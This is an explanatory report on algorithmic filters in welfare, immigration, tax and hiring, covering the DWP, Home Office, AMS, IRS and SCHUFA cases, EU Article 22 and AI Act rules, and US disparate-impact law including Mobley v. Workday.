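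DWP decided that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and kept the model, but promised to retrain it. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. An earlier internal analysis had also found disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released that analysis only after a freedom of information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

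### How much the UK model achieves

The department's main argument for the model is that it is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. DWP confusingly writes that this sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, the model could do at most twice as well, because that half alone would give the sample half the model's success rate. The phrase probably means that DWP draws the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests.

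A model that is 2.9 times as good as chance may still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. DWP doesn't publish the share of flagged requests that officials refuse, but its other figures suggest a rough limit. It estimates that between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it advanced that year was lost to fraud and error, or at most 7.5%. If the share of requests that are fraudulent is similar, which it may not be, at most about 22% of flagged requests (2.9 times 7.5%) are fraudulent.

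The savings are small. Peter Schofield, then the department's top civil servant, told MPs in a letter (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025) that the direct saving was less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused, or at most about £700 per refusal. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores about a million people a year. If it did so in all three years, roughly one score in 430 led to a refusal.

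Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. The National Audit Office had estimated in 2020 that fraudulent advances cost £100 million to £150 million over 18 months. The model is one of several controls, so how much of the fall in fraud is due to it is unknown. Schofield wrote that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent, so the random sample in the fairness assessment must serve a narrower purpose.

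Unlike the Dutch system, this one probably does little harm to most of the people it flags. A day's delay matters to someone with no money for food, but it is much less serious than a demand to repay a year's benefit. The department's defence that humans decide is also stronger here, because officials do not see the score. The claim that the model is needed is weaker, because it has saved little money.

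### Visas and removals at the Home Office

The Home Office, which runs UK immigration, used a much cruder filter on visa applications from 2015. Its "streaming" tool rated each application green, amber or red. Officials reviewed green applications quickly and red ones much more closely. Applicants whose nationality was on a secret list were more likely to be rated high-risk.

The ratings were based partly on earlier immigration decisions and breaches. Applicants from a listed country faced closer scrutiny and a greater chance of refusal, and those refusals could help keep the country on the list. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, two campaign groups, challenged the tool in court. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, shortly before the hearing, so no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

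The department now has another tool, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for officials to act on. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it in 2024. Officials who reject a recommendation have to explain why in writing, but those who accept one don't.

Agreeing with a recommendation is easier because officials must explain only their rejections. If an official reviews 40 recommendations in a day and each written explanation takes ten minutes, rejecting ten would add 100 minutes of work, while accepting all 40 would add none. The Home Office can accurately claim that a person decides every case, but that claim would mean more if officials had to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations, or for neither.

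### Jobseekers in Austria

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned a system that would have sorted jobseekers by their chance of finding work, which would affect how much help they received. The "high" group had at least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven months, and the "low" group had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else was "medium". Most support, such as expensive training courses, was to go to the medium group.

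The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weights for a person's characteristics and converts the total, x, into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In the version of the short-term forecast that the designers published, a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship and only compulsory schooling starts at 0.10, which gives a 52% chance. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, which lowers the chance to 49%. Being over 50 subtracts another 0.70, which lowers it to 32%, and a health limitation subtracts another 0.67, which lowers it to 20%. Caring duties subtract a further 0.15 for women but nothing for men.

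The AMS replied to critics that the weights described the labour market as it was. That may have been accurate, but a forecast that includes employers' prejudice still leads to less help for the people who suffer from it. The forecasts could also have been self-fulfilling. Someone in the low group who was not given a training course would be less likely to find work, and the next version of the model would be trained on that result.

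The aim of saving money on courses that wouldn't help was reasonable, but the model predicted who would find work, not whose chances a course would improve. Someone whose chance of finding work would rise from 20% to 50% with training has more to gain than someone whose chance would rise from 50% to 60%.

The AMS planned to introduce the system nationwide in 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The AMS won its first appeal later that year. The Administrative Court then overturned that decision and sent the case back. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system didn't breach data protection law, and confirmed that advisers kept full authority over decisions.

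The AMS won in court only after it had been forced to delete everything, losing work that cost about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out reviving the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf thinks the service would probably use newer AI methods if it started today.

Because the Austrian system never ran nationwide, nobody knows how often advisers would have overruled it. Poland's experience suggests they rarely would have. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group.

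### Choosing what to predict in tax audits

The Austrian model predicted something other than what the service needed to know, and a similar choice of what to predict shapes whom the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and co-authors found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low wages.

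An audit office can aim to find as many wrong returns as possible or as much unpaid tax as possible. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing another $1,000 and a second has a 30% chance of owing another $10,000. An office that wants few fruitless audits picks the first, while one that wants to recover the most money picks the second, because the expected recovery there is $3,000 instead of $800.

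The researchers simulated different ways of choosing audits among people who claimed the credit. When the model was set to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax, it didn't select Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. It did select them at a higher rate when it was set to minimise fruitless audits, or to find only wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. The same happened when the researchers limited how many complicated returns, such as those with business income, could be audited. Skilled staff take longer to audit those returns, so a shortage of auditors can itself shift audits towards poorer people with simple returns.

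In this case the fairer choice would also have found more unpaid tax, at least among people claiming the credit. It would have taken more of auditors' time, since complicated returns are harder to check. The IRS told the Senate in 2023 that its own early research supported the finding of a racial gap.

The UK benefits system makes a similar choice. The published fraud model of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) looks only for requests the department should refuse. Yet DWP estimates that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because they hadn't reported changes that would have entitled them to more, according to the National Audit Office. About a fifth of people on Disability Living Allowance get less than they could. A department could also use a score to find these people, and its mistakes would mostly waste staff time.

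### What random checks cost

The study of tax audits depended on data that many authorities don't collect. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers as part of its research programme, so the researchers could see how much tax people owed whether or not a score had flagged them. Without such a sample, an authority can't tell whether its model finds the riskiest people or the kinds of people the authority has always investigated.

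Keeping the random sample small limits the effort that random checks waste. According to DWP, flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as random ones. At that rate, officials who spent a tenth of their reviews on a random sample would find about 7% less fraud than if they reviewed only flagged requests, because nine tenths of the reviews would be as productive as before and the rest about a third as productive.

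Random checks also burden honest people whom nobody suspects. That is easier to justify when a check means a day's wait than when it means months without income, so an authority that finds its checks too harsh to use at random should probably make them gentler.

Outsiders also need data from randomly selected cases to check these models. Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefit for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed records that included a random sample, and reported in 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes more often than others. The agency suspended the model in 2025 after the data protection authority intervened.

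France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores most of the households it pays. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published the code of earlier versions of the scoring model, in which low income and unemployment raised a household's score. In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the country's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. The CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and the city of Rotterdam gave a similar answer about its own welfare model.

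The UK's public register of government algorithms had only 125 entries by March 2026, 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). In the entry for the advances model, DWP withholds the model's architecture, details of the data used to develop it and the scale of its use, citing a freedom of information exemption that protects law enforcement. Preventing fraud is a fair reason to keep the risk factors secret, but it hardly applies to the share of flags that turn out to be wrong.

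In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and what the results were for different groups. The minister replied that the department doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The reply leaves open whether the advances model still runs, because that model sends requests for advances to an official for review, which the department may not count as an investigation.

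DWP has also started testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. Only 21% of these reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Better targeting could spare many people a pointless review. The department has promised that staff will make every decision, and its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model doesn't perform as expected. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged authorities to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, 2026).

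## When does the law treat a filter as the decision?

Suppose software narrows 2,400 applicants to a shortlist of forty, and a recruiter hires one of them. The recruiter chose the person hired, but it is less clear who rejected the 2,360 applicants whose files nobody opened. The answer matters because European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. An employer can try to avoid the restriction by describing the software's score as preparation and having a person sign off on the result.

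### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

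An organisation may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Someone rejected under the contract or consent exception can put their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The conditions are stricter when the software relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

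A filter that counts as a decision can therefore be lawful. The EU data protection regulators' 2018 guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post. The employer may have no practical way to find suitable people without software, so automatic shortlisting may be necessary for a contract. The safeguards take far less time than the 200 or so hours needed to read every application. If one in twenty of the 2,360 rejected applicants asked for a review, spending five minutes on each of the 118 files would take about ten hours.

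Under the same guidelines, token human involvement isn't enough. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and has to consider the relevant data. A review of European cases by the think tank FPF (2022) found that a process could sometimes count as solely automated despite a person's involvement, even before the EU's highest court ruled on Article 22. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this view of Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their role was little more than symbolic.

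Uber's staff at least had the drivers' cases in front of them, but a recruiter working from a shortlist never sees the people the software left out. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified this as a gap in the usual reading of Article 22. An automated early stage can rule out an outcome for someone, even if a person judges carefully at the end.

### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay.

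OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and a broad outline of its method. It refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

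Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by itself. Whether the score had such effects depended on how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that they drew "strongly" on the score, and that a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases. Because the score played "a determining role" in lending, the CJEU held that producing it was itself a decision.

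The judges supported this by arguing that a narrower reading could let companies circumvent Article 22. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the score, since it would have decided nothing. The lender would owe her one but couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ would have lost a right she would have had if one company had done both the scoring and the lending. After the ruling, SCHUFA could score people for this use only if one of the exceptions applied and it provided the safeguards. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

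The finding about "almost all cases" concerned poor scores, and a lender could still refuse someone with a good score. Recruitment filters work the same way, because a low rank usually ends the application while a high rank only gets the file read.

The CJEU put no number on "almost all". Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court, had suggested asking whether the client draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". That test seems to concern a client's habits across many cases, which an investigator can count. But the same score may then be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. As Verfassungsblog points out, SCHUFA has to inform people before it knows how a client will use their scores. One solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. US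 credit-reporting law already lets people see their scores regardless of how they are later used.

### A CV ranker, a triage queue and a fraud flag

For a CV ranker, the key figure is how often anyone advances an applicant whom the software ranked low. If the recruiter reads only the top forty, no one below that advances, and it would be hard to call the ranking mere preparation for a decision. If recruiters search the whole pool themselves, as those at Jobindex did, a low rank has much less effect on who advances.

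Many employers fall somewhere in between. A recruiter might skim the other 2,360 files for ten seconds each, which would take about six and a half hours. A court could find this review meaningful because the recruiter was free to advance any applicant, or it could decide that nobody can weigh an application in ten seconds. Recruiters also read further down the list in slack weeks, so the same software might make the decision in one week and only inform it in another.

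A vendor that scores applicants for many employers, as pymetrics did, is in much the same position as SCHUFA. An employer that runs its own software can't attribute the decision to another company, and its automatic rejections fit the wording of Article 22 even without the SCHUFA ruling. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so an employer that says its recruiters look beyond the top forty should have records of them doing so.

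A triage queue is harder to classify because nobody is refused. The software determines the order, since the radiologist usually opens whatever scan comes next, but it is unclear whether a longer wait counts as a significant effect. In the FDA researchers' queueing model, the extra wait for patients the software didn't flag ranged from minutes to hours, and even a short delay can be grave for someone with an undetected bleed. Binns and Veale ask whether significance depends on potential effects or only on the actual effect on a particular person. If only actual effects count, a hospital can't tell in advance which patients Article 22 protects. If potential effects count, the stricter conditions for health data apply, and an unconscious patient can't give explicit consent.

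Whether a fraud flag counts as the decision depends on which decision is meant. In Britain, the flag from DWP's model determines who has to wait for a check on their advance payment. It doesn't determine who is refused, because officials probably refuse only a minority of the payments it flags. In the Dutch childcare scandal, families often went without payments while they waited for a check, so the flag did serious harm before anyone had reached a conclusion.

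In 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a system that combined Dutch government records to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The judges found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life. They stopped the system on human rights grounds and left open whether Article 22 applied.

Two weeks after the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Administrative Court applied it to the employment service's system for sorting jobseekers. It held that the score could itself be the decision if it largely determined what an adviser did, and left a lower court to establish the facts. The service won in the lower court in 2025, but that court had little actual use of the system to examine because it had never run nationwide.

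### What a rejected person can find out

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company could instead tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. SCHUFA could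 therefore no longer withhold an explanation just by calling its method secret.

Such an explanation is fairly easy to write for an applicant below a fixed cut-off. The employer might say that one more year of ward experience would have raised the score from 0.46 to 0.51. It is harder to write for a ranked list, because the change that would have lifted someone from 60th to 40th place depends on who else applied. Applicants also have to know that software rejected them before they think of asking for an explanation.

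### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a filter's status depends on its purpose, so lawyers can mostly avoid asking who made the decision. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and triaging emergency patients. Companies that make such systems must test them, check the training data for bias, document how they work and design them so people can oversee them. Organisations that use them must appoint competent overseers and tell people that a high-risk system is involved.

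Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system from the duties if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment. The exemption resembles SCHUFA's defence, but it is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will work, so a CV ranker can't qualify.

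The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret these provisions strictly. The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk. A system can't count as preparatory if it recommends an outcome, evaluates a case, or labels material "useful" or "less useful". The Commission also assesses linked systems as a whole, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a filter into small, harmless-looking parts. The Commission's page of examples, *Employment*, includes a background-checking tool that marks applicants as high risk. Recruiters may then exclude those applicants before anyone reads their files. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk even though the process formally includes human review.

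The table applies this reading to some common filters. The second row is based on *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, 2026), which explains that the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, but not those that only apply rules a person wrote.

| Filter | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Software that learns from past hires to rank applicants | High-risk |
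| Spreadsheet that removes applicants with too few years' experience | Outside the Act |
| Software that checks licence numbers against an official register | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Tool that orders emergency patients without assessing them clinically | High-risk |
| Software that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigation | High-risk |

The spreadsheet may reject as many good applicants as the ranking software does. The AI Act doesn't cover it, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any kind of automated processing, so a rejected applicant may still have rights there. An emergency triage tool that assesses patients will often be a medical device, and if the device rules require an outside body to check it, it is high-risk under a separate provision of the AI Act.

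General-purpose chatbots are a less obvious case. Some of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to shortlist applicants. The European Commission considers a system high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the developer does exclude them and an employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the developer's legal duties.

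The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft on 12 November.

The duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. Some bans already apply. For instance, an employer may not use a video interview that scores an applicant's enthusiasm from their face.

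Many filters now in use may stay exempt for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market by the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A ranking tool that an employer buys in 2026 and leaves unchanged could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, although vendors that often retrain their models will find it harder to argue that nothing significant has changed. The European Commission gives public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

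### Italy, Britain and a proposal to amend the GDPR

An Italian decree of 7 October 2026 forbids employers to leave hiring, dismissal and other major decisions entirely to software, even if the worker consents. But according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026), searching for and selecting candidates doesn't count as a final decision under the decree, even when it excludes someone from the later stages. The ban therefore doesn't stop employers from using software to reject candidates before the final decision.

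The decree can't cancel Article 22, because an EU regulation overrides national law. A rejected Italian applicant can still cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the filtering was itself a decision. The applicant loses only the additional Italian protection, but this happens at the stage where software rejects the most people.

Britain used to have the same rule as the EU. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* describes the old rule and its exceptions for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. Organisations can now let software make significant decisions on most ordinary legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests, unless the software uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They still have to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest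 it and ask for a human to step in.

Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This test deals with rubber-stamping better than the old wording did, but it leaves open whether dropping someone from a shortlist is itself a decision or a step towards the decision to hire someone else. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

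The regulator, the ICO, appears to take a strict view. It concluded that many employers probably rely on decisions without meaningful human involvement, which suggests that having a recruiter at the end of the process doesn't make up for automated screening earlier on. It has consulted on updated guidance for recruitment. When it audited makers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from details such as names.

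British employers now have less reason to pretend that a person made every rejection. They can admit that software rejected an applicant, as long as they offer a review. But the applicant has to ask for that review, usually without knowing whether the filter made a mistake.

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide. The exception for decisions necessary for a contract would apply even if a person could have made the decision instead. At present, an employer with 50 applications would struggle to show that automatic rejection is necessary, because someone could read them all in an afternoon. The right to contest the decision would remain, and so would the question of when a score counts as a decision. Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec reported in November 2026 that the EU institutions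 were still negotiating the proposal.

### Can a duty of human oversight work?

All these laws rely on a person at some point, and the AI Act goes furthest. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, resist automation bias and override the results.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that such duties achieve much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could oversee algorithms, which research shows they do badly. He also argued that the duties cause harm, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that an official will check it, and then blame the official when it fails. The experiments in which reviewers followed biased or mistaken recommendations give his view a good deal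 of support.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and let the public review both. A hospital or benefits office could produce this evidence by planting cases with known answers and counting how many errors its staff catch.

Defenders of human involvement reply that catching errors is only one reason for it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept that people are often poor at correcting machines, but argue that a person may also be there to take responsibility, give reasons or treat someone with respect. They say lawmakers should decide which of these they want and design the whole process around it. A benefits official who hears that a claimant missed an appointment because of a funeral may add something even if they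 are no better than the software at predicting fraud. That defence depends on the official meeting the claimant, and a job applicant ranked 900th cannot expect to meet a recruiter.

Sarah Sterz and co-authors (2024) write that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. A recruiter with a shortlist may be well trained, attentive and fair, and so meet the last two conditions. But the recruiter knows nothing about the people the filter removed and can do nothing for them. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to open a rejected file, so an employer could appoint an excellent overseer who sees only the applicants the software selected.

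Green's criticism is therefore strongest against a duty that someone can meet by signing off at the end. It has less force against rules that have a person look at rejected cases, such as a right to contest a refusal or a requirement to review a sample of them. The right to contest already exists in the GDPR and in British law, but it depends on applicants coming forward. A sample would also include people who never suspected that software had turned them away.

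## Who answers for a discriminatory filter in the United States?

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer may let software reject applicants without human involvement, as long as the result doesn't break another law, usually one against discrimination. American courts therefore have less reason to ask whether the software or the recruiter made the decision. They ask whether a screening step excluded one group more than another and whether the employer had a good enough reason to use it. In newer cases, they also ask whether the software vendor is liable.

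### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that it can also cover unintentional discrimination. Duke Power had kept its Black employees in the labour department. From 1965 it let people transfer out only if they had a high school diploma or passed two aptitude tests. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers and nobody had shown that they were closely related to the jobs.

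A claim of this kind is called disparate impact. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and it proceeds in three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

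The first step requires a filter's pass rates by group, and the applicant has to identify which filter caused the gap. But if the parts of a process can't be separated for analysis, the 1991 law lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. The second step usually depends on evidence that the filter's scores track performance on the job.

The third step can depend on a difference of a few percentage points. In Li and colleagues' study, the exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic interviewees than the company's recruiters did, and more of its interviews would have led to a hire. An applicant challenging the recruiters' screening could point to a model like that, though probably only to a version that ignores race. If the company had already been using the supervised model, it could reply that the exploring model would produce about five fewer hires per hundred interviews and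 so isn't equally effective.

### One bad stage is enough

The early filter in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) was a written exam. Four Black employees of a state welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. They had to pass the exam to keep the job, and they sued after failing it. About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed, and it took steps that an appeals court described as affirmative action.

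| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that its "bottom line" was a complete defence because Black candidates had done better overall. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII protects each person's chance to compete, and the 11 promotions did not help the four people the exam had excluded. If Black candidates had passed at the same rate as white candidates, about 12 more of them would have reached the second stage. The state could still defend the exam by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

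An employer therefore can't excuse a biased CV filter by interviewing generously afterwards. However, the case concerned a pass-or-fail exam, and a ranked list has no official pass mark. An applicant in 900th place would probably have to show that recruiters never read that far, perhaps using the software's records of which files they opened.

### The federal government stops enforcing

The EEOC used to investigate disparate-impact cases and sometimes bring them itself. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026), the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases a month later and cut off funding for state agencies that brought similar ones. The article also cites widespread reports that an internal memo told staff in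 September 2025 to close all such complaints.

Someone who complains to the EEOC about a filter's unequal effects can now expect a right-to-sue letter, which lets them go to court at their own expense, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance*. The agency is also filing fewer lawsuits overall. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 109 in the year to September 2026, against a ten-year average of 140.

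The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the legal argument for the retreat in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). It reasons that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than others, so an employer that could lose a lawsuit over numbers alone will be tempted to even them out by choosing people by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, because it feared being sued, and lost a discrimination case for doing so.

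The office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent, and it would make each of the three steps harder for applicants. Applicants would need to set out a causal link at the start of the case. Common requirements would count as job-related unless they were irrational. Any alternative would have to serve the employer just as well, including on cost.

The insurer in Shafiq's study shows how much the second change matters. It had required insurance experience for years, but among the people it hired, those with experience did slightly worse. Under the usual reading of the law, the insurer would have to show that the requirement was related to the job, and its own sales records would make that difficult. Under the office's reading, the requirement would probably survive because it is plausible.

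Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They also say that the office relies heavily on an opinion in Ricci that only Justice Scalia signed, and that its reading would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the needs of the job.

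The former leaders have the stronger argument about current law, because the opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts. It is less certain how the Supreme Court will rule. The office also relies on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 decision that narrowed a similar effects-based test in voting law. Critics answer that a case about drawing electoral districts has little bearing on hiring.

The office expressly did not address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. That helps the plaintiffs in the largest American case about a hiring filter, because their age claim has advanced the furthest. But age law also gives employers an easier defence, which is that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

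### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday over seven years and was rejected within minutes each time. Suing the employers would have meant dozens of separate cases, each about one rejection.

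Discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, so Mobley's lawyers had to fit Workday, a software company, into one of these categories. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because its customers may have handed it their traditional job of advancing some candidates and rejecting others.

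The Workday ruling relied heavily on how much the software did by itself. As in the SCHUFA case, a vendor faces more legal risk the more its clients' decisions depend on the score. The ruling also means that an applicant might hold one company responsible for rejections by many employers. But it was an early ruling on whether the claim could go ahead, so Workday can still contest the facts.

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. This mainly allows the lawyers to contact people, and the judge decides later whether the claims are similar enough to try together. In an age case, unlike most class actions, people have to sign up to take part. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, invited anyone who had applied through Workday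 since 24 September 2020 and was at least 40 at the time. They had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

A June 2026 ruling let most of the other claims continue, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law shouldn't protect people who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere. Judge Lin let their claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor acting as an agent can be directly liable under that law, even if the employer would not be.

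A claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer also survived. It alleges that software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. Workday had objected only that the plaintiff added the theory too late, so the judge didn't assess its strength. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck allegations about Workday's own hiring because both went beyond the changes she had allowed to the complaint.

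In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class status on their race, sex, age and disability claims. They argued that separate lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026). They are challenging three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a CV with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

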